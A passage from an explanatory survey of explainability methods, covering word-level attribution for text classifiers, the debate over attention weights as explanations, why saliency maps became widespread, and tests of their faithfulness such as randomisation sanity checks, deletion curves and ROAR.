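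A second classifier might give 0.75 to "not" alone and 0.45 to "bad" alone, with the same scores as before for the full phrase and the empty text. It adds 0.25 for "not" and subtracts 0.05 for "bad", so it has learned nothing about negation. Yet its Shapley values are the same as the first classifier's. The wide-kernel version of LIME also gives the words the same weights for both classifiers, although displaying its errors would reveal the difference.

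One remedy is to treat the whole phrase as a single feature, which would get an attribution of 0.2. Yang, Folke and Shafto list phrases among the possible units of an explanation by features. But someone has to decide in advance which words to group, and in a long document the relevant pairs may be far apart.

### Word deletion and gradients on word vectors

The simplest method for text is occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, instead of covering a patch, and measures the drop in score. For "not bad", the drops of 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 0.9, although the phrase scores only 0.2 more than the empty text. Deletion correctly shows that both words support the positive score in this phrase. But it can also leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike the training data, so the damaged grammar may cause part of a drop.

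Gradient methods need an extra step, because nobody can make a word slightly brighter. A language model first converts each word to a word vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the gradient gives a rate of change for each of them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, use a formula that amounts to adding up gradient times input over the whole vector and ignoring the sign:

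g_t = |Σ_j e_tj · ∂y/∂e_tj|

Here e_tj is the j-th number in the vector of word t, and y is the output. A word with the vector (2, −1) and rates of change of 0.3 and 0.1 gets a score of |2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1| = 0.5. A slightly altered vector generally does not correspond to any word, so the gradient describes changes that could not be made to the text.

### Models trained to select a rationale

Another approach builds the selection of words into the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train two networks together. The generator reads the text and selects some of its words, called the rationale, and the encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. No one has to mark the important words in the training data. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the quantity to minimise, summed over the training texts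 x with correct answers y:

E[(enc(z, x) − y)² + L(z)]

where z is a selection drawn from the generator and enc(z, x) is the encoder's prediction. The penalty L(z) favours short rationales with few gaps. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as a model that used the full text, while in most cases keeping no more than 30% of it.

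This explanation is not post-hoc, and the prediction depends only on the selected words. But the generator processes the whole text, so its choice of words could itself pass on information. It might select a comma in every negative review and a full stop in every positive one. The encoder would then predict correctly, but the rationale would not show the reader what made the review positive or negative.

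Zhou and colleagues tested rationale models on beer reviews they had altered so that they knew which words a model must use. They assigned positive and negative labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so a model could do well only by using the articles. With one exception, the rationale models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes selected articles from the irrelevant half and missed relevant ones. Someone reading these rationales would wrongly conclude that the irrelevant articles had influenced the prediction.

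### The dispute over attention weights

Many text classifiers have an attention layer, whose weights can look like an explanation when displayed as a heatmap. The models in the early dispute were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce one vector for each word. The attention layer gives these vectors weights that add up to 1, and the model classifies their weighted sum.

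Jain and Wallace argued against this for two reasons. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. For film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with word deletion. For messages about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was about 0.1. They also found that very different weights could give the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the score stayed at 0.01 when they constructed alternative weights that emphasised "was". Shuffling the weights at random changed this score by a median of only 0.006.

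Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the model. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one. Some of the datasets were also poor tests, because accuracy on the sports messages and on news articles hardly fell when every word was given equal attention. Changing the weights there could therefore not matter much.

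Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether learned attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The alternative weights come from a network they trained to imitate the original network's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's.

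| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the alternative weights did much worse on three of them, so attention weights are not arbitrary. The test shows that the highlighted words are useful to another model, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on them.

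The beer reviews provide a more direct test because the relevant words are known. Zhou and colleagues trained an attention model that reached over 97% accuracy when only the articles could help it predict the label. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% when averaged over 11 training runs. A likely reason for this low share is that each word's vector in a recurrent network also contains information about its neighbours, so the model can attend to "beer" and still use the "the" before it.

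Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention to find out which words mattered when other methods were designed for that purpose. Using those methods seems the most practical answer to the dispute, though attention weights can still be useful for studying how a network combines information. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance, and their human studies still led them to reject it as a way to build trust and reliance. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate was unlikely to end soon.

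### How people misread word heatmaps

Even an accurate heatmap can mislead people who misperceive its colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random, separately for each participant, so they could distinguish the effect of a word's shade from the effects of its length, meaning and position.

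Across 7,500 ratings, the shade had by far the strongest effect, so participants mostly read the heatmap as intended. Several other factors also had an influence:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight characters, probably because they covered a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that participants mixed in their own view of what should matter.
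- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.
- A word's rank among the shades in its sentence mattered in addition to its own shade.

Some comments support the idea that people substitute their own judgement. One participant rated a full stop only 3, despite its red shading, because they saw no reason for it to be important. This is a serious problem for debugging, where a developer may need to notice that a full stop is unexpectedly important.

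Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 participants and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and time again affected the ratings. A third study had 60 participants and used real scores from Integrated Gradients. The effect of word length appeared again, but the effects of sentence length and time did not.

The third study also compared the usual heatmap with two alternatives. Bar charts, which give each word's bar the same amount of space, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to compensate for predicted errors removed the drift over time, but distorted the effect of word length in a different way. Most of the other biases remained. The study did not test images, but superpixels also vary in size, so a large one might seem more important than a small one of the same colour.

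### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models make attribution harder because a prompt can contain many thousands of tokens and the output is a whole reply. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) groups methods for scoring prompt tokens into four families: perturbation, surrogate models such as LIME, gradients, and decomposition, which includes relevance propagation. It notes that the newest methods combine several of these strategies and uses one of them, AttnLRP, to study prompts that ask a model to design algorithms.

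Gradients remain in use too. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use them to measure how each earlier token affects one logit, the whole distribution over possible next tokens, or the model's certainty. When they tested six models on two datasets by removing tokens, the versions for the whole distribution and for certainty significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

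The choice of baseline is still unsettled. For a language model trained to fill in masked words, the mask token is a reasonable stand-in for missing information because it appears many times in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients in a diffusion model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position. Models that only predict the next token have no such learned baseline, and they have not learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the probability of the reply given the full prompt with its probability when one token could have been anything in the vocabulary. The prompt stays the same length, so the other tokens keep their positions.

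Some scores for prompt tokens don't explain the model that gives the reply. *VISTA* (2026) removes tokens one at a time and measures how far the vector representing the prompt's meaning moves. Removing a word could move this vector a long way but hardly affect the reply. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores tokens to shorten prompts, but it takes the scores from smaller models related to BERT, an older language model. These scores may be good enough for deciding what to cut, but they aren't evidence of what the large model used.

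*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) looks inside the model before returning to the words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's activations as many features of which only a few are active at a time, each ideally with a single meaning. The method first gives each internal feature a_i an importance ψ_i, then follows the gradients back to each number x_k in the input's word vectors:

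Φ_k = Σ_i ψ_i · ∂a_i/∂x_k

The framework is applied to language models for clinical neuroscience. In the "not bad" example, an internal feature for negated criticism could in principle show the interaction between "not" and "bad", which separate word scores lose. But the framework's last step divides the importance among the words again.

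## Why did saliency maps become so common?

Saliency maps became common mainly because they are convenient. A developer can often make one for a finished classifier in seconds, with free software and without new labels or training. Doctors and regulators also wanted explanations, but their demand explains the general interest in explanations better than the choice of saliency maps. The maps' visual appeal probably helped too, and it can make a method popular whether or not the method accurately reflects how the classifier works.

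### How common they are

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reports that Grad-CAM alone had more than 20,000 citations, though a paper can cite a method without using it. Of the 68 user studies in the review, 57.4% used Grad-CAM and 20.6% used SmoothGrad, the second most common method. The review included only studies of saliency maps, so these percentages don't show how common saliency maps are compared with other forms of explanation.

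*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) classified 312 papers by the form of explanation they used. Each paper had introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The most common form was feature importance, a set of scores like those from LIME or SHAP. Heatmaps also explain by features but were counted separately, so explanations by features were even more common overall.

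The newest counts come from medical imaging. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, a literature review, found Grad-CAM in 9 of its 19 studies from 2026. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies of classifiers that recognise standard views in ultrasound scans. Of these studies, 48 used Grad-CAM or a related method, six used concepts, and four used prototypes or examples. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* counted 305 studies with post-hoc explanations. Visualisations such as Grad-CAM made up 53.4% of these, feature scores such as SHAP and LIME 36.4%, and examples only 2%.

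Saliency maps are the usual choice of researchers who explain their classifiers, but in some medical fields, most studies use no explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used one, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

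There is less evidence about how often products use saliency maps. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that feature importance was by far the most popular technique, used in six of the eight deployments they list. But the most common version was Shapley values, and their main example is a company that explains credit decisions from tables of data. Only one of their case studies involved heatmaps of images. A company that analysed video of drivers used them to check whether its smile detector relied on the mouth.

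### Who wanted explanations?

AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin in 2012, but nobody could read its reasoning from its weights. Zeiler and Fergus published their saliency maps the following year, as did Simonyan and colleagues. Wider interest developed more slowly. Nauta and colleagues found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then steady growth from 2016 and a large jump in 2018. They note that the early counts may be low partly because terms such as "explainable AI" were not yet in use. The timing fits the idea that accurate but opaque networks created a need for explanations, though this need applied equally to explanations by example or concept and so can't account for the success of saliency maps in particular.

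Some of the demand for explanations came from medicine. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that medicine requires a high level of accountability and therefore transparency. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, wrote that the opacity of deep learning had restricted its clinical use. A heatmap on a scan seems to meet this demand, because a radiologist can compare the highlighted area with the place where the disease should be visible.

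Some of the demand for explanations also came from regulation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Banks have to audit their models under guidance such as SR 11-7 in the United States. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted explanations partly to comply with current or forthcoming rules, and one company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions.

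However, the law probably had little to do with the choice of saliency maps. The passage from the GDPR doesn't name a technique, and the regulation took effect in 2018, after the main saliency methods had appeared. It also concerns the people affected by a decision, whereas most of the explanations that Bhatt and colleagues found in use went to the engineers who built the model. Some interviewees described pressure from executives, and some organisations had come to treat explainability as a formality. A saliency map takes seconds to make, so it would be an easy way to satisfy that formality, but this is an inference.

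### Little work for the developer

Researchers who use saliency maps often say the maps became common because they are convenient. The brain tumour review credits Grad-CAM's success to its simplicity and its ability to work on any trained convolutional network. It adds that LIME and SHAP spread more slowly because they need careful sampling or approximation. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* says Grad-CAM is widely used because it requires no change to the network. These researchers may not know why others chose the method, but the history of class activation mapping supports their judgement, since Grad-CAM became the standard after it removed CAM's need for retraining.

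Bhatt and colleagues provide further evidence from a rival method, influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. Over half of the organisations favoured them for this purpose, but only one had deployed them. That organisation, an insurer, wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, but the calculation took too long and tended to return unusual drivers who influenced every prediction.

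Researchers also kept using heatmaps when they adopted transformers, a newer network design. In the fetal ultrasound review, 14 studies used attention rollout, which calculates the heatmap differently from earlier methods. This suggests that the popularity of saliency maps does not depend on any single algorithm.

Free software reduces the work further. Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME as a Python package, and Lundberg did the same with SHAP. With Captum, a user can compute a Grad-CAM map in a few lines of code by specifying the network, a layer, a class and an image. A few more lines enlarge the map and lay it over the photograph. By contrast, Jeyakumar and colleagues had to write their own implementation of explanation by examples for their 2020 study because they found none ready to use. It is hard to tell how much of the popularity of saliency maps is due to software, because programmers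 also tend to write software for methods that are already popular.

Some saliency methods are less convenient than others. Jeyakumar and colleagues had to choose a segmentation algorithm and tune several settings to get acceptable image explanations from LIME, while for Grad-CAM++ they only had to choose a layer. Heatmaps are also inconvenient in large numbers. The company with the smile detector could inspect the maps for one video but had no useful way to combine the maps from 100 million frames, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames.

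### A ready-made benchmark

Saliency maps can also locate objects, which gave early papers a number to report. ImageNet already included boxes that people had drawn around objects, so Simonyan and colleagues, and later the inventors of CAM and Grad-CAM, could compare their maps with these boxes at little extra cost. The pointing game, another common test, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box:

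accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Researchers could thus claim that each new method measurably improved on the last. Explanations by examples or concepts don't mark a place in the image, so they could not be scored on this benchmark.

The benchmark's influence on adoption is an inference, but similar measurements were common. Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 measured exactly one property of their explanations, often coherence, meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. Such tests measure plausibility, so they can penalise a faithful map. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, for example, the map would peak on the water and count as a miss.

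### Maps that look right

Anyone can see which part of a heatmap is red without knowing how the software calculated it. Nguyen and colleagues count this among the main advantages of saliency maps, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists "visually intuitive" results among Grad-CAM's strengths. But being easy to read can also make a map more convincing. If the red region covers the dog in a picture labelled "dog", the map seems to confirm both that the classifier works and that the explanation is correct.

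Researchers often relied on this impression. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers introducing a method supported it only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who warned in 2018 that visual inspection can be misleading. Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the reason the classifier gave the label "bird".

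An unfaithful method can spread when researchers choose methods by how their maps look. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 80 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. A faithful method highlights the background in those 20, and the maps look like failures. A second method outlines the main object every time, so all 100 of its maps look right. A researcher who chooses by eye will prefer the second method, although it is wrong in the 20 cases where a faithful map would have revealed a problem. Its maps also make better figures for a paper. Other researchers then see the method in print and adopt it, and later papers have to include it as a comparison.

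Bhatt and colleagues found a similar tendency in industry. Organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, and many tried to make their explanations match it as closely as possible. The company that explained credit decisions found that LIME's results, unlike those based on Shapley values, often went against human intuition. LIME's random variation may have been a real fault here, but a counterintuitive explanation can also accurately describe a strange model.

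In the oral cancer review, 31 studies used Grad-CAM and only three used methods listed as "saliency maps". If these were plain gradient maps, they needed no more computation than Grad-CAM, which suggests that people don't choose a saliency method for convenience alone. Grad-CAM's smooth patches look much clearer than a gradient map's speckles, but Grad-CAM also locates objects more accurately. No one has measured how much of its popularity is due to appearance.

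Researchers now test saliency maps more often, but many still use them without testing. Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence was falling by 2020. In the fetal ultrasound review, only 22 of 78 studies measured faithfulness, and four reported evidence from users that explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them judge when to trust the model.

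### What the rivals require

Other forms of explanation ask more of the developer, the viewer or both.

| Form | What the developer needs | What the viewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A trained network, or only its scores for some methods | See which region stands out |
| Examples | Training images and a measure of similarity or influence | Work out what the images have in common |
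| Concepts | A list of concepts, often with labels for every training image | Understand the concepts |
| Prototypes | A network trained to compare images with typical cases | Judge whether the image resembles them |
| Circuit analysis | An expert who traces and tests parts of the network | Follow a technical account of how those parts interact |

Explaining a classification with examples requires access to training images at the time of explanation, which is a problem if the images are confidential. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that examples can reveal personal information, such as another patient's scan. A saliency map largely avoids this risk because it needs no image other than the one being classified.

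Concept bottleneck models predict human-chosen concepts from an image, then use these to predict the class. A classifier of chest X-rays might first estimate whether the heart is enlarged and whether there is fluid around the lungs. Doctors can correct one of these estimates and see whether the diagnosis changes, which a saliency map does not allow. But the original version required people to label the concepts in a large collection of images, and predicting the class from only a few concepts could reduce accuracy. Newer versions avoid the labelling by using a vision-language model to compare images with a written list of concepts, or build the concepts on top of an already trained network. According to Nguyen and colleagues, such models can still rely on shortcuts in the data instead of the intended concepts, so the extra work does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

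Prototype networks have a similar drawback, because the comparison with typical cases is part of the classifier and has to be trained. Circuit analysis can work on an existing network, but it takes far more expert time than generating a heatmap, because researchers have to work out how groups of units and connections compute something. It also tends to explain a mechanism in the network rather than the decision on one photograph.

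### Do users prefer saliency maps?

If saliency maps became common because people liked them best, users should choose them over the alternatives. Jeyakumar and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 455 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and the participant chose the better explanation. The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was offered. If participants had no preference, each method would score about 50%.

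| Explanation | Photographs | Short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | not tested |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% |
| Gradient saliency map | 39.4% | not tested |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 38.9% | 25.8% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% |

For photographs, participants overwhelmingly preferred examples, as they did for audio recordings (70.9%) and heartbeat signals (84.8%). They preferred highlighted features only for text. At least in this study, then, the popularity of saliency maps for images does not reflect ordinary users' preferences. However, the photographs came from CIFAR-10, whose images are so small that heatmaps may have been at a disadvantage.

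Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people disliked maps that contradicted their intuition, such as one that highlighted the sky around an aeroplane instead of the aeroplane. The training examples usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position, which made the prediction seem reasonable. But participants could not tell from these examples whether the classifier had used the aeroplane or the sky. Their choices measure how satisfying they found an explanation, which is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to the classifier.

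The study's participants had no expertise in machine learning, but engineers and researchers usually choose the method, which may be why practice does not match the participants' preference. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found feature importance in 58 studies and examples in only 14, half of which also showed feature importance.

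## How can one test whether a map reflects the classifier?

A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" because of the grass, since most dogs in its training photographs stood on lawns. A map that outlines the dog would be plausible, because a person would point to the dog too, but a faithful map would highlight the grass.

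Researchers test a map's faithfulness indirectly because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary classifier used, so there is no known correct map for comparison. They randomize the network's weights and see whether the map changes, or remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the classifier's score falls. They can also alter the training data so that they know in advance what the classifier has to use.

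### Randomising the weights and the labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this minimal requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

For the weight test, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. After each step, they computed a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

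The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on random ones. For the second network, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained it until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could do so only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

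They measured the similarity between two maps in several ways:

- Rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, with or without the signs of the attributions.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the maps by their average value, contrast and pattern.
- A comparison of histograms of gradients shows whether the edges in the two maps run in similar directions.

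Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues cite a supporting mathematical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that under certain conditions, guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image, even with random weights.

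The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. In the maps for a picture of a small bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation ignoring the signs of the values remained high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, which copies the picture's structure into the map even if the gradients are noise.

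### The comparison with edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues also placed saliency maps for three photographs beside the output of an edge detector, and some of the maps closely resembled it. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the weight test.

A very small network shows how edges can get into a map without any learning. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Up to nine positions of the filter include any given pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is

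∂l/∂x = Σ a · w

where w is the weight that falls on the pixel at each position, and a is 1 if the ReLU there is active and 0 if it is not. In a uniform area, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient is the same for every pixel. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the nine weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they do not prove it.

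### What does a pass or a failure mean?

Critics of the randomisation tests agree that a map should depend on the network. They dispute whether failing a test shows that a method's maps do not, and whether a better result means a better method.

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the signs of its attributions. This seems the fairer comparison for a program that processes the numbers, because the signs are part of the method's output. But a viewer who sees only absolute values on a colour scale still can't tell a trained network from a random one.

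The choice of images can also produce a failure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit too. The maps of the trained and the random network then look alike, and both may be correct.

To remove this coincidence, they designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they sometimes added a rectangle or a circle to the digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they put two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about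 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation now passed. In the examples pairing an espresso with a baboon, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one not trained on the pairs highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other. Their evidence, mainly example maps, shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. It does not help someone with an ordinary photograph of one centred object, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has been trained.

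Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. The pattern part of SSIM for patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.50, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so a method that produced pure noise would get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

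A randomised network also keeps some of its old behaviour. Suppose the upper layers are random but the lower layers are intact and do not respond to the surface of a lake. The upper layers cannot use the lake, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the change. Binder and colleagues observed this with LRP maps of VGG-16. Other features stayed prominent, because regions with high activations in the intact layers tend to contribute most to the output even when the weights above them are random. In ResNet-34, some connections carry information past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer, the 1,000 raw class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

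Binder and colleagues also compared the weight test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the class score. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the weight test. This result does not establish which ranking is right, because several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP and removal tests also have faults. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to decide whether the weights affect the map at all.

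Hedström and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the weight test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, which proposes two new versions. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of using a similarity measure. They report that both versions give more reliable results.

The test is still used, and its result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares a vision transformer's built-in maps before and after full randomisation. The top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, but the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, two-patch maps with scores (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) have a cosine similarity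 of 0.98, even though they rank the patches in opposite order.

Some new methods still fail the randomisation test, while others pass. The masks in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, but across 100 photographs the regions selected before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP maps made before and after randomisation of the last three layers of VGG16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Such a result needs explaining before anyone uses the method for debugging. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative.

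### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests use the trained network as it is. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, and the class score should fall quickly if the map ranks them correctly. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Samek and colleagues developed an early version of the deletion test, and Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests when they introduced RISE.

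Suppose two maps of the same photograph produce these class scores:

| Share of pixels changed | Map A, deletion | Map B, deletion | Map A, insertion | Map B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

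To get the area, we average the scores at the two ends of each step, multiply each average by the step's width of 0.25 and add the four results. For deletion with map A, this gives 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. A better map has a lower area for deletion and a higher area for insertion, so map A does better on both tests.

The curves do not depend on human judgement of what the map should highlight. If the classifier relied on the grass, a map of the grass would score well and an outline of the dog would score badly. But deletion shares a weakness with occlusion. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that if either of two features is enough for the classifier to predict the class, the test treats whichever it removes first as useless.

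Like the explanation methods that hide pixels, the test uses images unlike any in the training data, so the curve can fall because evidence was removed, because the image is unusual, or both.

### Retraining on the damaged images

One answer is to let a network get used to the damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed this test, known as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

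1. Make a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original network.

The new network has been trained on images with the same kind of damage, so missing pixels are not unfamiliar input. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have contained information that the network could not get from the remaining pixels.

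Many popular methods did poorly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did clearly better than random.

However, the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises boats by the water, and a faithful map highlights the water. Once the water is removed from the images, a new network may learn to recognise boats by their hulls and be just as accurate. The correct map would then fail the ROAR test. Zhou and colleagues make the general objection that when two features allow the same accuracy, retraining cannot show which one the original model used. ROAR measures how well a method finds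 information that is hard to replace, which is useful to know but different from faithfulness.

ROAR also needs a new round of training for every method and every share of removed pixels, and it evaluates methods, not individual maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) left ROAR out of its comparison for these reasons.

Retraining does not remove the influence of the fill. If a map outlines every dog and the test paints the outlined area grey, a new network can learn that a dog-shaped grey patch means "dog" and stay accurate although the dog is gone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROAD (Remove and Debias) to address this. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the shape of the removed area is harder to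 see. It then tests the original network without retraining, which saves most of the computation. The filled area is still blurry, so ROAD reduces the problem of unfamiliar images but does not eliminate it.

### When the metrics disagree

If removal tests measured faithfulness well, different versions of the test should rank the methods similarly. Tomsett and colleagues checked this on a network that classified the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) on all 10,000 test images, and included an edge detector as a control.

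They evaluated each map in three ways. First, they removed up to 100 pixels, starting with the most important according to the map. Second, they removed up to 100 starting with the least important, which should barely change the classifier's score if the map is good. Third, they removed single pixels and correlated each change in the score with the pixel's attribution. For each metric, they filled the removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

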